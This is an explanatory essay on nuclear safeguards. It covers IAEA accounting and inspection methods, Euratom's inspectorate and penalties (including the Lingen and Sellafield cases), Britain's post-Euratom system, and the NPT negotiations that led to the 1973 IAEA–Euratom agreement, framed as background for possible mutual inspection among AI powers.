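# Regional and Mutual Inspection: Euratom, ABACC and the Prospects for Peer Inspection Among AI Powers

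## Nuclear safeguards and who carries them out

Nuclear safeguards are the accounting, measurements, seals, cameras and inspections used to verify whether nuclear material stays in peaceful or declared use. Uranium and plutonium can fuel a power station or, after further processing, a bomb, so a government that wants reactors without alarming its neighbours must be able to show where its material is. Most governments do this through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a worldwide body founded in 1957 and based in Vienna. Two smaller inspectorates work within their own regions. Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, covers the European Union. Argentina and Brazil have inspected each other since the early 1990s through ABACC, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials.

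When neighbours or rivals inspect one another, they may satisfy each other but leave everyone else in doubt. Euratom and ABACC have both faced this problem throughout their history, and the leading AI states would face it too if they tried to check each other's work.

The IAEA's operation is large but not lavish. In 2025 it carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications across 191 states, operated nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

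### What inspectors look for

Under the agreements that most states have signed, inspectors look for diversion and for undeclared activity. Diversion means removing declared material from peaceful use, either to make a nuclear explosive or, in the standard wording, "for purposes unknown". Because of that last phrase, inspectors have to prove only that material has left peaceful use and nobody can account for it, not that anybody is building a bomb.

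Undeclared activity covers material or plants that a state failed to report, as well as secret work inside a plant that it did report. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) gives the example of an operator who puts unreported uranium targets into a safeguarded reactor, irradiates them to make plutonium and takes them out again. A state can combine diversion with undeclared activity. It might divert declared spent fuel, extract the plutonium covertly at a declared plant, and turn it into metal at a site unknown to inspectors. Good bookkeeping could expose the diversion of the fuel but not the metal production at the secret site.

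The significant quantity is the standard for judging how much missing material matters. It is the approximate amount from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be excluded. For plutonium it is 8 kg. For high enriched uranium, which contains at least 20 per cent of the fissile isotope uranium-235, it is 25 kg of that isotope. These figures allow for losses in manufacture, so they are not the same as critical masses.

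The IAEA also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into metal weapon components, assuming it had already built and tested every plant required. Plutonium metal would take seven to ten days, plutonium in spent reactor fuel one to three months, and low enriched uranium three to twelve months. Inspectors therefore have reason to return to a plutonium store far more often than to a stock of fresh reactor fuel.

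### Accounts, measurements, seals and cameras

Safeguards start with a declaration in which the state describes the design of each plant and reports what nuclear material it holds. Operators divide their sites into material balance areas, zones for which they can measure whatever enters, leaves or stays, and keep a ledger for each. Inspectors compare the ledgers with the state's reports. Then they count and weigh items, take readings with radiation detectors, and send samples to a laboratory.

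The central calculation is simple and can be shown with an imaginary plant that makes plutonium fuel. The plant starts the year with 120 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg, ships out 310 kg, and measures 109 kg on site at the closing stocktake.

Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

120 + 300 − 310 − 109 = 1 kg

One kilogram is missing on paper. That need not mean that anyone took it. Powders and liquids stick to pipes, and every scale and assay has an error. In a plant that handles material in bulk the IAEA expects a result other than zero, and sometimes the result is negative, an apparent gain. (A store of sealed, countable fuel assemblies is another matter: there the figure should be exactly zero, and anything else calls for investigation.)

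The useful comparison is therefore between the missing amount and the expected error. The IAEA's standard figure for plutonium fuel fabrication is a standard deviation of 0.5 per cent. For the 300 kg that came in, that is 1.5 kg, so a discrepancy of 1 kg is unremarkable. If the closing stock had been 101 kg, the discrepancy would have been 9 kg, which is six times the expected error and more than one significant quantity, and the operator would have had to explain it.

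By the same arithmetic, accounting alone may not reveal a diversion at a large plant that separates plutonium from spent fuel. The standard figure for measurement error at such plants is 1 per cent. A plant that separated 800 kg a year with that error would have an expected error of 8 kg, so a whole significant quantity could go missing within one standard deviation. The standard figures date from the 1970s and a modern plant may do better, but the problem grows with the size of the plant. A thief could take a little at a time and let the loss pass as measurement error, a method on the IAEA's list of ways to conceal a diversion. The list also includes inflated shipping records, dummy fuel assemblies, and material borrowed from another plant in the same country during an inspection.

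Seals and cameras provide some of the monitoring between inspections. A seal shows whether someone has opened a container since the last visit, though it cannot keep them from opening it. If the seal is intact, the inspector does not have to measure the contents again. A camera records what happens while no inspector is there. Neither is conclusive on its own. A seal may have been broken by accident, for example, so the IAEA measures the material again to find out whether any is missing.

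All of these tools work only at places the inspectors know about. To look for what a state has not declared, the IAEA uses other methods, including satellite images and swipe samples. An inspector takes a swipe sample by wiping a surface with very clean cotton cloth. A laboratory then examines the particles on the cloth, some about a thousandth of a millimetre across, for traces of unreported work.

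### The agreements behind the inspections

Inspectors have only the access a state has agreed to give. Four legal texts set most of the terms. Two of them are known by their numbers in the IAEA's information circular (INFCIRC) series, and the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints both.

- The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, obliges states without nuclear weapons to forgo them and to accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material.
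- INFCIRC/66, from 1965, is the model for facility-by-facility safeguards, under which the IAEA inspects only the plants, equipment and material that a particular agreement names.
- INFCIRC/153, approved in 1971, is the model for comprehensive safeguards agreements, which cover all nuclear material in all of a state's peaceful activities.
- The Additional Protocol, whose model text dates from 1997, gives the IAEA more information and wider access, chiefly so that it can look for undeclared activities.

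The IAEA developed the Additional Protocol after learning in the early 1990s that some states with comprehensive agreements, of which Iraq is the best known, had been running nuclear work at undeclared sites. The older agreements already legally covered nuclear material at those sites, but inspectors had no good way of finding it because they spent most of their effort checking records at declared sites.

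Safeguards coverage remains uneven. By the end of June 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force and 144 of them also had Additional Protocols, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). India, Israel and Pakistan have agreements that cover only specific facilities, as Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* notes. The five nuclear-weapon states under the NPT (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) have voluntary offer agreements, under which each state lists civil sites that the IAEA may inspect and the IAEA picks from the list.

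The legal basis also limits what the IAEA can conclude. The agency can draw its "broader conclusion", that all nuclear material in a country remains in peaceful activities, only if the state has both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol. In a statement to the IAEA's Board of Governors, the EU (2026) treated that pair of agreements as the current standard under the NPT. The EU reported that the IAEA had drawn the broader conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating another 63.

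### Four kinds of inspector

Two inspectors using the same detector in the same building may produce findings that differ considerably in value to an outsider, depending largely on who pays them and who reads their reports.

| Kind of inspector | Employer | Reports to | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| National authority | The inspected state | Its own government | A country's nuclear regulator |
| Peer | The other party, or a joint body that both parties staff | The other party, or the joint body | Argentine inspectors at Brazilian plants, working through ABACC |
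| Regional inspectorate | A standing body that a group of states has set up | That body | European Commission inspectors, for Euratom |
| Worldwide agency | The IAEA | The IAEA's Director General and, through that office, its Board of Governors | IAEA inspectors |

Every comprehensive safeguards agreement begins with the state checking itself through a national authority. INFCIRC/153 requires the state to run its own system of accounting for and control of nuclear material, and the IAEA then checks that system's findings. Without this system, the IAEA would have no accounts to audit. But a government that wanted to divert material would control the people keeping the accounts, so national inspection alone can reassure outsiders only as far as they already trust the government.

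Peer inspectors answer to a country that has reason to be suspicious, because it would be in danger if its neighbour cheated. Outsiders may find this less reassuring, because two neighbours could come to share an interest in not reporting violations. ABACC belongs in two rows of the table because it is a standing regional body with its own legal personality and its inspections are mutual, with Brazilians inspecting in Argentina and Argentines in Brazil. Euratom's inspectors are regional but not peers in this sense. They work for a common institution, and no member state sends its own officials to inspect another's plants.

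IAEA inspectors are the only ones in the table who provide external verification, meaning inspection by a body that the inspected states and their close partners do not control. Even so, under INFCIRC/153 the inspected state may object to an individual inspector, and the IAEA must then propose another, though repeated refusals can go to the Board. The IAEA must also protect industrial secrets and may share what it learns with other governments only within narrow limits. A country worried about its neighbour therefore gets a conclusion from the IAEA but very little of the evidence. Its own inspectors would see the plant for themselves, which is one reason a state might want mutual inspection even where the IAEA already inspects.

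### Three relations to the IAEA

Neither Euratom nor ABACC now replaces the IAEA. Writers sometimes call either one an "alternative" to it, which can mean any of three arrangements.

A regional body *replaces* IAEA inspection when the IAEA does no inspections in the region and accepts the regional findings as sufficient. INFCIRC/66, an older set of IAEA rules, gives this idea some support. It restricts transfers of safeguarded material out of a state, but in some cases allows them to a country under a different safeguards system if that system is "generally consistent" with the IAEA's and the IAEA accepts it. The clause covers shipments of particular material and does not give any region a general exemption.

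A regional body is *checked by* the IAEA when the body keeps the accounts and carries out inspections, and the IAEA then tests its findings. INFCIRC/153 describes the same relation between the IAEA and a national system. The IAEA must make full use of the national system and avoid unnecessarily duplicating its work, but it must also make its own measurements and observations. These duties are in tension, because each measurement the IAEA accepts from someone else saves money but makes it less independent.

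The two bodies work *in parallel* when each inspects under its own mandate and reaches its own conclusion without needing the other's. Either could then report a problem when the other had found none, even if they visited the plant on the same day or shared a camera.

In practice, the IAEA both checks the regional bodies' work and inspects alongside them, and the balance between the two has shifted over the years. Euratom and ABACC each have a comprehensive safeguards agreement with their member states and the IAEA. Under these agreements, the regional body handles the nuclear material accounts and runs inspections, and the IAEA also inspects. According to the IAEA, under its 1992 arrangement with Euratom the two were to share equipment and schedule inspections jointly, so that the IAEA could spend less while keeping its ability to verify independently.

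France comes closest to an exception. Euratom's safeguards cover French civil plants. Because France is a nuclear-weapon state, the IAEA inspects only where France has offered access and the IAEA has accepted. Euratom may be the only inspectorate from outside France at the remaining civil sites. It has not replaced the IAEA there, because the NPT never required France to accept IAEA inspection.

"Alternative" also has a narrower use in the long dispute over whether ABACC's inspections can substitute for an Additional Protocol. In this use, the proposal is for a regional body to replace only the extra access that the Protocol would give the IAEA, while ordinary IAEA inspections continue.

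## Euratom's inspectorate and its powers over operators

Euratom's inspectors deal directly with companies. A firm that runs a reactor or a fuel plant in the European Union declares its nuclear material to the European Commission, the EU's executive body, and Commission officials visit the site to check the declaration. If the firm breaks the rules, the Commission can penalise it. The national government learns of the firm's reports and may send someone on the visit, but the inspectors do not need its permission.

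These powers date from the treaty that Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany signed in Rome in 1957. They appear in Articles 77 to 85 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016).

### Why six governments agreed

Euratom's founders set it up partly for economic reasons, because nuclear investment was expensive and conventional fuel looked scarce. A nuclear community also seemed a good way to advance European integration, as Sudakovova (2019) recounts in *BREXATOM*.

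Worries about West Germany were a bigger reason for the inspectorate. In 1954, as part of the agreements that allowed it to rearm, West Germany had promised not to make nuclear weapons on its territory. France and other neighbours wanted to know what German companies were doing with uranium and plutonium. The German government resisted controls that applied to Germany alone. Common inspection of civil industry in all six countries suited both sides, and the safeguards articles do not mention Germany.

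France did not want such limits on its own military work. It was already moving towards a bomb, and in 1956 its prime minister, Guy Mollet, assured the National Assembly that Euratom would not prevent one. The treaty therefore excludes defence material from inspection.

A credible European inspectorate also appealed to the six because it could spare them American inspections. In the 1950s the United States was the only Western country with much enriched uranium to sell, and it normally wanted its own inspectors to check how buyers used it. Under a 1958 cooperation agreement, it let Euratom apply the safeguards to American material, subject to consultations and checks on how well the system worked.

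Article 77 of the Euratom Treaty requires the Commission to satisfy itself that nobody diverts nuclear material from its declared use, and that users comply with the commitments Euratom has made to foreign suppliers and international organisations.

### What operators have to report

The treaty requires anyone who sets up or runs a nuclear plant to describe it to the Commission and keep records of the material in it. The details are in a regulation that the Commission writes and the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, approves. The current version is the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2025). For a large new plant the main deadlines are these:

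| When | What the operator sends |
|---|---|
| Once it has defined the main design options | A preliminary description of the plant |
| At least 200 days before the first nuclear material is due | A full technical description |
| By 15 November each year | An outline of the next year's activities, with provisional dates for stocktakes |
| At least 40 days before a stocktake | The programme for it |
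| Within 15 days of the end of each month | A report of every change in its stock of nuclear material |

The Commission then writes rules for the individual plant, after consulting the operator and the government. The rules specify where the operator must measure material, how often it must take inventory, and what seals and cameras the inspectors will use. The Commission issues them as a decision addressed to the operator, which therefore owes its legal duties to the Commission.

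Plants that process spent fuel must also get the Commission's approval for their chemical techniques, because they can separate plutonium. The Commission may require owners to deposit surplus plutonium or enriched uranium in a store it supervises, but it must return the material on request.

The 2025 regulation took effect on 6 July of that year and replaced one from 2005. An evaluation in 2022 had concluded that the old rules worked but were losing effectiveness as the industry and its technology changed, according to the European Commission (2025). The new regulation makes several changes:

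- Operators must involve the Commission while they are still designing a complex plant, and again when they plan major modifications or decommissioning.
- New reporting templates cover novel reactors, deep repositories for spent fuel, and the plants that seal the fuel in canisters before burial.
- Holders of small amounts of material have less to report.
- More of the reporting is electronic.

Early involvement matters most for repositories, since inspectors cannot measure fuel once it is sealed deep underground. The inspectorates had already worked this way in Finland, where they jointly planned safeguards for an encapsulation plant and repository (Euratom, 2025).

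The European Commission originally proposed that the rules also apply to non-nuclear items covered by Euratom's agreements with supplier countries (*Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2023)793*, 2023), but the final regulation covers only nuclear material.

### Access and penalties

The Commission must consult a government before sending an inspector to its country for the first time, and that consultation covers all the inspector's later visits. On showing their credentials, inspectors may at any time enter any place, see any data and question anyone who works with safeguarded material, as far as the task requires. The government can ask for its own officials to accompany them, but those officials must not delay the inspection.

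If a company refuses entry, the Commission applies for an order from the President of the European Court of Justice, who must rule within three days. When delay would be dangerous, the Commission can issue the order itself and seek the President's approval afterwards. In both cases the national authorities must then give the inspectors access, because the Commission has no police of its own.

Article 83 lists four penalties for companies, in order of severity:

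1. a warning;
2. the loss of special benefits, such as financial or technical assistance;
3. up to four months under outside administrators;
4. the withdrawal of some or all of the company's nuclear material.

The list of penalties does not include fines. The Commission decides on the penalty without asking the government, but the two must agree on who any administrators will be, and the government must ensure that the penalty takes effect. If a company appeals, the penalty is suspended unless the Court orders otherwise.

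The Commission can also set a deadline for a government to end a violation and, if the government misses it, take the case directly to the Court.

### The Lingen shipment of 1990

In May 1990 a fuel factory at Lingen, in north-western Germany, accidentally sent three boxes of low enriched uranium to the United States by air. The factory belonged to Advanced Nuclear Fuels GmbH, whose American parent company regularly sent it uranium and took back the empty containers.

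The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 1 August 1990* (1990) describes how two containers were wrongly labelled as empty. On 8 May staff moved a pallet holding the containers to take out one box of uranium pellets, then left the pallet outside near the empty containers and forgot about it. Three days later another employee loaded it onto a lorry with 72 empty containers. The employee in charge saw the radioactivity labels but assumed from the containers' location that they were empty, and relabelled them as empty.

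The boxes went by road to Luxembourg airport and by cargo plane to Seattle. On 15 May the parent company's plant at Richland found the uranium during a routine radiation check. The seals showed that nobody had removed any of it. The German company, which had not noticed the loss, informed the Commission the next day.

The boxes held about 147 kg of material, including at most 5 kg or so of uranium-235. For low enriched uranium, the IAEA's significant quantity is 75 kg of uranium-235. Euratom's general rules at the time did not even require advance notice of every export this small. The usual threshold was one "effective kilogram", a unit that gives more weight to uranium of higher enrichment:

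Effective kilograms = weight × enrichment²

(49.84 × 0.027²) + (97.15 × 0.0395²) ≈ 0.19

The company had broken the rules because the decision covering its own plant required notice of smaller exports too. It had also failed to record the change in its stock.

The Commission accepted that this was an accident. The factory's annual stocktake had matched its books to within about 0.1 per cent of the stock. But the company had no back-up check that would have caught the mistake, and it constantly shipped containers. The Commission therefore considered a warning too mild and put the company under administration for the full four months, for safeguards matters only. The administrators could see every document and give orders to managers and staff. The German government agreed to the appointments in a letter of 15 August, according to the European Commission (1990), and the administrators' term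 began on 21 August.

The company challenged the penalty in October. The European Court of Justice granted the Commission's request for immediate enforcement on 7 December (*Order of the Court*, 1990), when two weeks of the four-month penalty were left. By then the company had said it did not object to the administrators staying. A less cooperative company might have escaped much of the penalty by appealing.

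Euratom responded severely to a small mistake that its inspectors had not found. They did better at Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland, where they pointed out weaknesses in the accounts after a stocktake in March 1991, according to a later European Commission decision.

### Sellafield and the warning of 2006

Sellafield, on the coast of north-west England, held far more dangerous material than Lingen, and its operator belonged to the British state. The Commission started with the government, ordering it in 2004 to bring waste storage at the site into line with Euratom's rules. It complained of poor accounts and inadequate access for inspectors, according to The Irish Times' *EU warns UK to clean up Sellafield or face fines*. Britain submitted a plan in June for B30, the waste store in question. In September the Commission announced that it would take Britain to court anyway, according to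 a minister's answer in Hansard's *HC Deb 14 September 2004 vol 424 c1535W* (2004).

Two years later, the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 15 February 2006 pursuant to Article 83* (2006) gave British Nuclear Group Sellafield a formal warning for inadequate accounting and reporting. The decision did not find that any material had gone missing or been diverted. The company had four months to correct the problems and six more to prove that the corrections worked, according to The Irish Times' *Sellafield told its accounting 'not good'*. A Commission spokesman told edie, an environmental news service, that Sellafield had sent some information late and failed to report technical changes to the plant.

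The same news service reported that inspectors had found nearly 30 kg of plutonium unaccounted for in February 2005, although this did not directly prompt the warning. That is almost four significant quantities, but it could have been a measurement error. The IAEA's standard error for plants that separate plutonium is 1 per cent, so 30 kg is one standard deviation for a plant that has processed 3 tonnes.

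Sellafield received the mildest penalty on the list, while Lingen had received the second most severe for a few boxes of reactor fuel. The Commission was punishing faults in each company's controls, and the amount of material was only one consideration. It repealed the Sellafield warning in August 2009 (European Commission, *Streszczenie decyzji Komisji z dnia 3 sierpnia 2009 r*, 2010).

### What Euratom checks, and how often

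The Commission checks whether material stays in the use its owner has declared, not whether that use is peaceful. Declaring material for military use would not in itself put a French owner in breach of Article 77. In the 26 EU members without nuclear weapons, the stricter test comes from the NPT and IAEA safeguards.

Defence material is exempt while a state is specially processing it for military use, and afterwards if it is kept in a military establishment under an operational plan. This boundary is hard to apply in France, where some plants may serve both civil and military programmes, and the 2025 regulation provides special procedures for them. The Court of Justice ruled more broadly in 2005 that military installations fall outside the treaty, according to InforMEA, a database of environmental law. That case concerned waste from a British military reactor, not safeguards.

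French civil plants, by contrast, are inspected often. Calvez, Bon Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Implementation of Safeguards Inspection Regimes in Euratom Member States*, used 2019 figures to count about 300 inspections a year by Euratom alone and about 20 that involved the IAEA. France has no national safeguards inspectorate, so Euratom does most of the checking. It began unannounced inspections at the reactors of EDF, the French power company, in 2013, and inspection effort there has since risen by about 60 per cent. Euratom also runs its own laboratory at La Hague, the French plant that separates plutonium from spent fuel.

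In 2016, more than 130 Euratom inspectors carried out 1,167 inspections across all member states, which then included Britain. Nearly a tenth were unannounced. About 60 per cent were joint inspections with the IAEA, which also verifies Euratom's findings.

### What Britain had to replace

Euratom inspected British civil plants from 1973 until the end of 2020, when its safeguards stopped applying there and Britain needed a complete system of its own. The withdrawal agreement drafted in 2018 required that system to match Euratom's in effectiveness and coverage. Sudakovova described the preparations as they happened, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Safeguards Annual Report 2025* describes the result.

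| Function | Under Euratom | Britain's replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for operators | Commission regulation | The Nuclear Safeguards (EU Exit) Regulations 2019 |
| Inspectors | Commission officials | Additional inspectors at the Office for Nuclear Regulation, the national regulator |
| Accounts | Operators reported to the Commission | A new computer system; operators report to the regulator, which reports to the IAEA |
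| IAEA inspection | Agreement among Britain, Euratom and the IAEA | New agreement between Britain and the IAEA, with an Additional Protocol |
| Nuclear trade | Euratom's agreements with supplier countries | Britain's own agreements with the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan and Euratom |
| Equipment | Euratom's property | Transfer to British ownership, with payment to the EU |

In 2025 the regulator sent the IAEA more than a thousand accounting reports containing about 500,000 lines of data. It also carried out 20 inspections and sought improvements from operators after two of them.

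Britain could not replace the foreign inspectors by itself. The IAEA made 31 inspections in 2025, but only at four facilities on two sites. The country has 67 material balance areas and more than 130 small holders of nuclear material, so at most British locations the only routine inspectors now work for the British state. France has around 300 Euratom inspections a year, but the comparison is rough because its nuclear industry is much larger and a count of visits does not reflect how long each one lasts.

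If a country that already has nuclear weapons leaves Euratom, the loss of Euratom inspections probably matters little to its neighbours' security. A member without nuclear weapons would still face full IAEA inspection if it left.

### Supranational or mutual?

Euratom is better described as supranational enforcement than as mutual inspection, because a body above the member states applies common rules to the companies inside them. According to the Commission's 2023 memorandum, safeguards are an exclusive power of Euratom and the Commission acts as regulator. Euratom is often grouped with mutual inspection because its member states all accept outside inspectors.

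Euratom's inspectors work for the European Commission, not their home governments. A French citizen may inspect a German fuel plant, but the Commission recruits that inspector, assigns the visit and receives any report of a violation. If France came to distrust Germany, it could not order a Euratom inspection of a German plant.

Member governments still have some power over one another. They approve the safeguards regulation in the Council, and if a government ignores a Commission order to end a violation, any member state concerned can take that government to court. They can also benefit from the Commission's work without inspecting anything themselves. Ireland had long complained about Sellafield, across the Irish Sea, and its environment minister called the Commission's 2004 order a "hugely significant development".

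Euratom's strength comes from institutions that few rival states share. By 1957 the six founders were willing to accept a common court and a Commission whose decisions would bind their companies directly. Argentina and Brazil had no comparable institutions when they began inspecting each other.

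## How the IAEA came to verify Euratom's inspections

By the mid-1960s Euratom had been inspecting civil nuclear plants for several years, and its members without nuclear weapons wanted the rest of the world to accept those inspections as sufficient. The NPT of 1968 instead required IAEA safeguards in every state without nuclear weapons that joined it, including the five in Euratom. Those five won the right to negotiate with the IAEA as a group. Since then, the two inspectorates have had to settle how much of the work the IAEA can leave to Euratom while still reaching its own findings.

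### The American draft of 1965

The United States presented its first draft of the treaty to the disarmament conference in Geneva in August 1965. Article III, on safeguards, was vague. Each party would "cooperate in facilitating" the application of IAEA "or equivalent international safeguards" to peaceful nuclear work, but no government was obliged to admit inspectors. The Soviet negotiator Timerbaev (1999) points out in *Russia And Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968* that "equivalent" referred to Euratom.

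The Americans had kept the wording loose because their allies disagreed about IAEA inspection. George Bunn, a lawyer in the American delegation, describes the split in *Brief History of NPT Safeguards Article* (2006). Belgium and the Netherlands supported a treaty even if it meant admitting some IAEA inspectors. France took no part in the talks. West Germany and Italy opposed IAEA inspection, partly because some of the inspectors might be Soviet citizens.

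France had raised the same objection in November 1964, when its high commissioner for atomic energy, Francis Perrin, told Glenn Seaborg, the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission, that IAEA inspectors could come from any country, including Russia. Under Euratom, the European Commission could assign inspectors to their home countries, which the IAEA could not do, according to Södersten (2019), in *The Changing Landscape of Non-proliferation and the EU*. A West German plant might therefore receive a West German inspector.

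Companies in these countries also feared industrial espionage, and thought competitors in the nuclear-weapon states would gain an unfair advantage by having no inspectors on site. In 1967 the United States and Britain tried to address the complaint by offering to open their civil plants to the IAEA. Both governments could still exempt any plant for national security reasons. The French nuclear official Goldschmidt, in *The Negotiation of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)*, compared the offer to a traveller choosing which suitcases customs officers may open. The Soviet Union refused to make a similar offer.

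The resistance came partly from concern about espionage, but according to Bunn, West Germany and Italy were also unsure whether they wanted to give up the right to acquire nuclear weapons some day.

### Soviet objections and American worries

The Soviet Union did not fully support IAEA safeguards until 1963. In the agency's early years, it had likened them to a spider's web for trapping developing countries. Fischer (2007), a former IAEA official, attributes the change above all to concern about West Germany's growing nuclear industry. A senior Soviet official, Igor Morokhov, told Seaborg much the same in September 1966. He indicated that if West Germany put its reactors under IAEA safeguards, the Soviet Union would see that Eastern Europe followed.

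Soviet diplomats dismissed Euratom's inspections as self-inspection, because West Germany belonged to the body that would be clearing it. *Soviets Continue to Denounce American Interpretation of Nonproliferation Treaty* (Hughes, 1967), a US intelligence note from that April, reported that the Soviets wanted Article III to mention the IAEA and leave Euratom out. William Foster, the chief American negotiator, had told President Johnson in December 1966 that the Soviets would never accept a system in which America's allies inspected one another.

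The Soviet complaint was partly unfair. France, Belgium and the Netherlands had strong reasons to keep nuclear weapons out of German hands, so they were unlikely to want a lax inspectorate. According to Timerbaev, Soviet officials took this into account when they later judged that IAEA checks on top of Euratom's would be enough. But they would not rely on the allies' suspicion of West Germany alone. With only Euratom inspections, Moscow would have had no inspector of its own choosing or from a neutral body to alert it if the allies' interests changed.

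Washington worried instead about the precedent that exempting Euratom would set. Secretary of State Dean Rusk said in a television interview that he had no doubts about Euratom's safeguards, but that he had to persuade some 120 other countries, any of which might form a small group, inspect themselves and turn outsiders away. White House adviser Spurgeon Keeny warned that an exemption would encourage a "Sovatom" and an "Arabatom". The United States would have had great difficulty trusting a Soviet-led inspectorate's report on East Germany. Japan, which had no regional body to join, also objected to letting Euratom's members inspect themselves.

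Euratom's record was hardly in dispute. Its inspections satisfied its own members and the United States, but they could not reassure hostile outsiders, and a treaty meant for the whole world had to reassure them too.

### The bookkeeper and the accountant

Adrian Fisher, deputy director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, suggested how both inspectorates could work in the same plants. Euratom would be like a company's bookkeeper, responsible for the accounts and the basic inspections. The IAEA would be like an outside accountant, who visits periodically to check whether the bookkeeper's system can be trusted. The accountant does not repeat every entry, but outsiders can rely on the result because the accountant does not work for the company.

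Comparing Euratom to a bookkeeper understates what it does. A bookkeeper records the firm's own transactions. In a nuclear plant the operator does that, and Euratom already audits the operator, so the IAEA would be auditing an auditor. When the Americans raised the idea informally with experts from Euratom countries, some were interested but others opposed it, and their governments could not agree.

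In March 1967 the Americans proposed giving Euratom and the IAEA up to three years after the treaty took effect to agree on how the IAEA would verify Euratom's safeguards. Euratom's safeguards would continue in the meantime, but if the two organizations failed to agree, IAEA safeguards would apply automatically. The West German government rejected the proposal, although its foreign minister, Willy Brandt, thought it acceptable.

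Junior negotiators in Geneva found the solution. Bunn and his colleague Culver Gleysteen met Timerbaev and another Soviet diplomat, Vladimir Shustov, for informal talks, including some on a boat on the lake and on a trip up a mountain above Montreux. During these talks, Timerbaev proposed that states could conclude their safeguards agreements with the IAEA "either individually or together with other States".

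The phrase never mentions Euratom, but it let Euratom's members deal with the IAEA as a bloc. It also had good precedents. The IAEA's statute already permitted safeguards on multilateral arrangements if the parties asked for them, and the Latin American states had just used similar wording in their treaty for a nuclear-weapon-free zone. The Soviets liked having a neutral source to cite. Above all, the phrase postponed the hardest question. The treaty would require the IAEA to verify, and a later agreement would settle how many inspectors it could send and what they could do.

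Neither pair of diplomats had permission to negotiate the text. According to Bunn, they agreed that each side would tell its own capital that the other had drafted it. Foster privately told Rusk the truth. The plan nearly failed when the American ambassador in Moscow discussed the text with the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko. Each man attributed it to the other's side, and the ambassador's report of the conversation confused the State Department.

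The United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical treaty drafts to the conference on 24 August 1967, with Article III left blank. American diplomats spent the autumn trying to persuade their allies to accept the new wording for that article. On 5 October the US ambassador to the European Communities gave the Commission a memorandum, Schaetzel (1967), *Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty*, which supported the draft on the ground that Euratom's members could negotiate collectively. West Germany still objected. In December President Johnson wrote to urge its chancellor, Kurt Georg Kiesinger, to accept it, and on 18 January 1968 the two powers presented a complete treaty.

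### The agreement of 1973

Euratom's members without nuclear weapons had all signed the NPT by the end of 1969, but they refused to ratify it until they had a satisfactory agreement with the IAEA. This gave them considerable bargaining power, because the treaty was worth little without West Germany. That power helped them influence INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's 1971 model agreement.

Euratom's members were also under pressure. According to Fischer, once the NPT was in force, the United States could no longer legally supply fuel for West German, Belgian or Italian reactors until those countries had ratified the treaty and accepted comprehensive safeguards. The IAEA reported at the time that, during the talks on the model agreement, states outside any regional group also wanted the special terms that Euratom's members were seeking.

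The negotiations with Euratom began in November 1971 and took seven rounds. On 5 April 1973 Euratom, the IAEA and seven states signed the result in Brussels. (Denmark and Ireland, which had just joined the Community, gave up their separate IAEA agreements for it.) The text is known by its document number, INFCIRC/193, and appears in full in the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement between Belgium, Denmark, the Federal Republic of Germany…* (1973). A protocol attached to it divides the work:

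| Task | Euratom | IAEA |
|---|---|---|
| Plant designs | Collects the information from operators | Examines it jointly with Euratom |
| Accounts | Gathers operators' reports, keeps central accounts and reports to the IAEA every month | Receives the reports |
| Inspections | Carries out its own | Attends some of Euratom's, and observes or takes measurements |
| Samples | Takes its own | Normally takes its samples from the same randomly chosen batches |
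| Results | Sends its working papers if the IAEA attended, and a report if it did not | Reaches its own finding |

The IAEA's agreement with Euratom applies to Euratom the rules that INFCIRC/153 sets for national systems. Euratom keeps the accounts of nuclear material, and the IAEA verifies them. The IAEA must make its own measurements but avoid unnecessary duplication, and it must take "due account" of how effective Euratom's system is. Argentina and Brazil later accepted similar clauses in their own agreement with the IAEA.

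Euratom's members also obtained a limit on the number of IAEA inspectors in their plants. For each plant, the two inspectorates calculate in advance how much inspection effort each will make, and under normal conditions the IAEA may not exceed its figure. The limit holds only while Euratom supplies the reports and carries out the inspections it has promised.

The IAEA could accept a limit because it did not need to repeat everything. Fischer, in *IAEA/EURATOM Agreement*, an explanation from 1973, described a "thin" layer of IAEA samples on top of Euratom's "fatter" one. An imaginary case shows how this works. Suppose Euratom measures 100 containers and the IAEA measures 20 of them again, chosen at random. If Euratom's results are false for ten of the 100, the chance that the IAEA misses all ten is:

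(80/100) × (79/99) × … × (71/91) ≈ 0.095

The IAEA would therefore find at least one false result about nine times in ten, while making only a fifth of the measurements. But if only one result is false, it has a one in five chance of finding it. Checking a small sample is good at exposing an inspectorate that is careless or dishonest on a large scale, but much weaker against an isolated falsification. The sample must also be random, because the check would be worthless if Euratom or the operator could predict which 20 containers the IAEA would pick.

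The Euratom states ratified the NPT in 1975. According to Timerbaev, the IAEA did not begin applying safeguards there in practice until 1978, eight years after the treaty took effect.

### Observers and joint teams

Under the protocol, IAEA inspectors had to rely on observing Euratom's inspectors wherever that was enough for their purposes, an arrangement that became known as the observation regime. They could do other work if the two bodies had agreed on it beforehand, or if an unforeseen need was "essential and urgent". At some plants, particularly those making mixed oxide (MOX) fuel, which contains plutonium, inspectors from both bodies worked in joint teams instead.

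By observing, the IAEA respected Euratom's position but obtained rather weak evidence. An observer can see someone weigh a container and record the figure, but it is harder to tell whether the scale is accurate without testing it.

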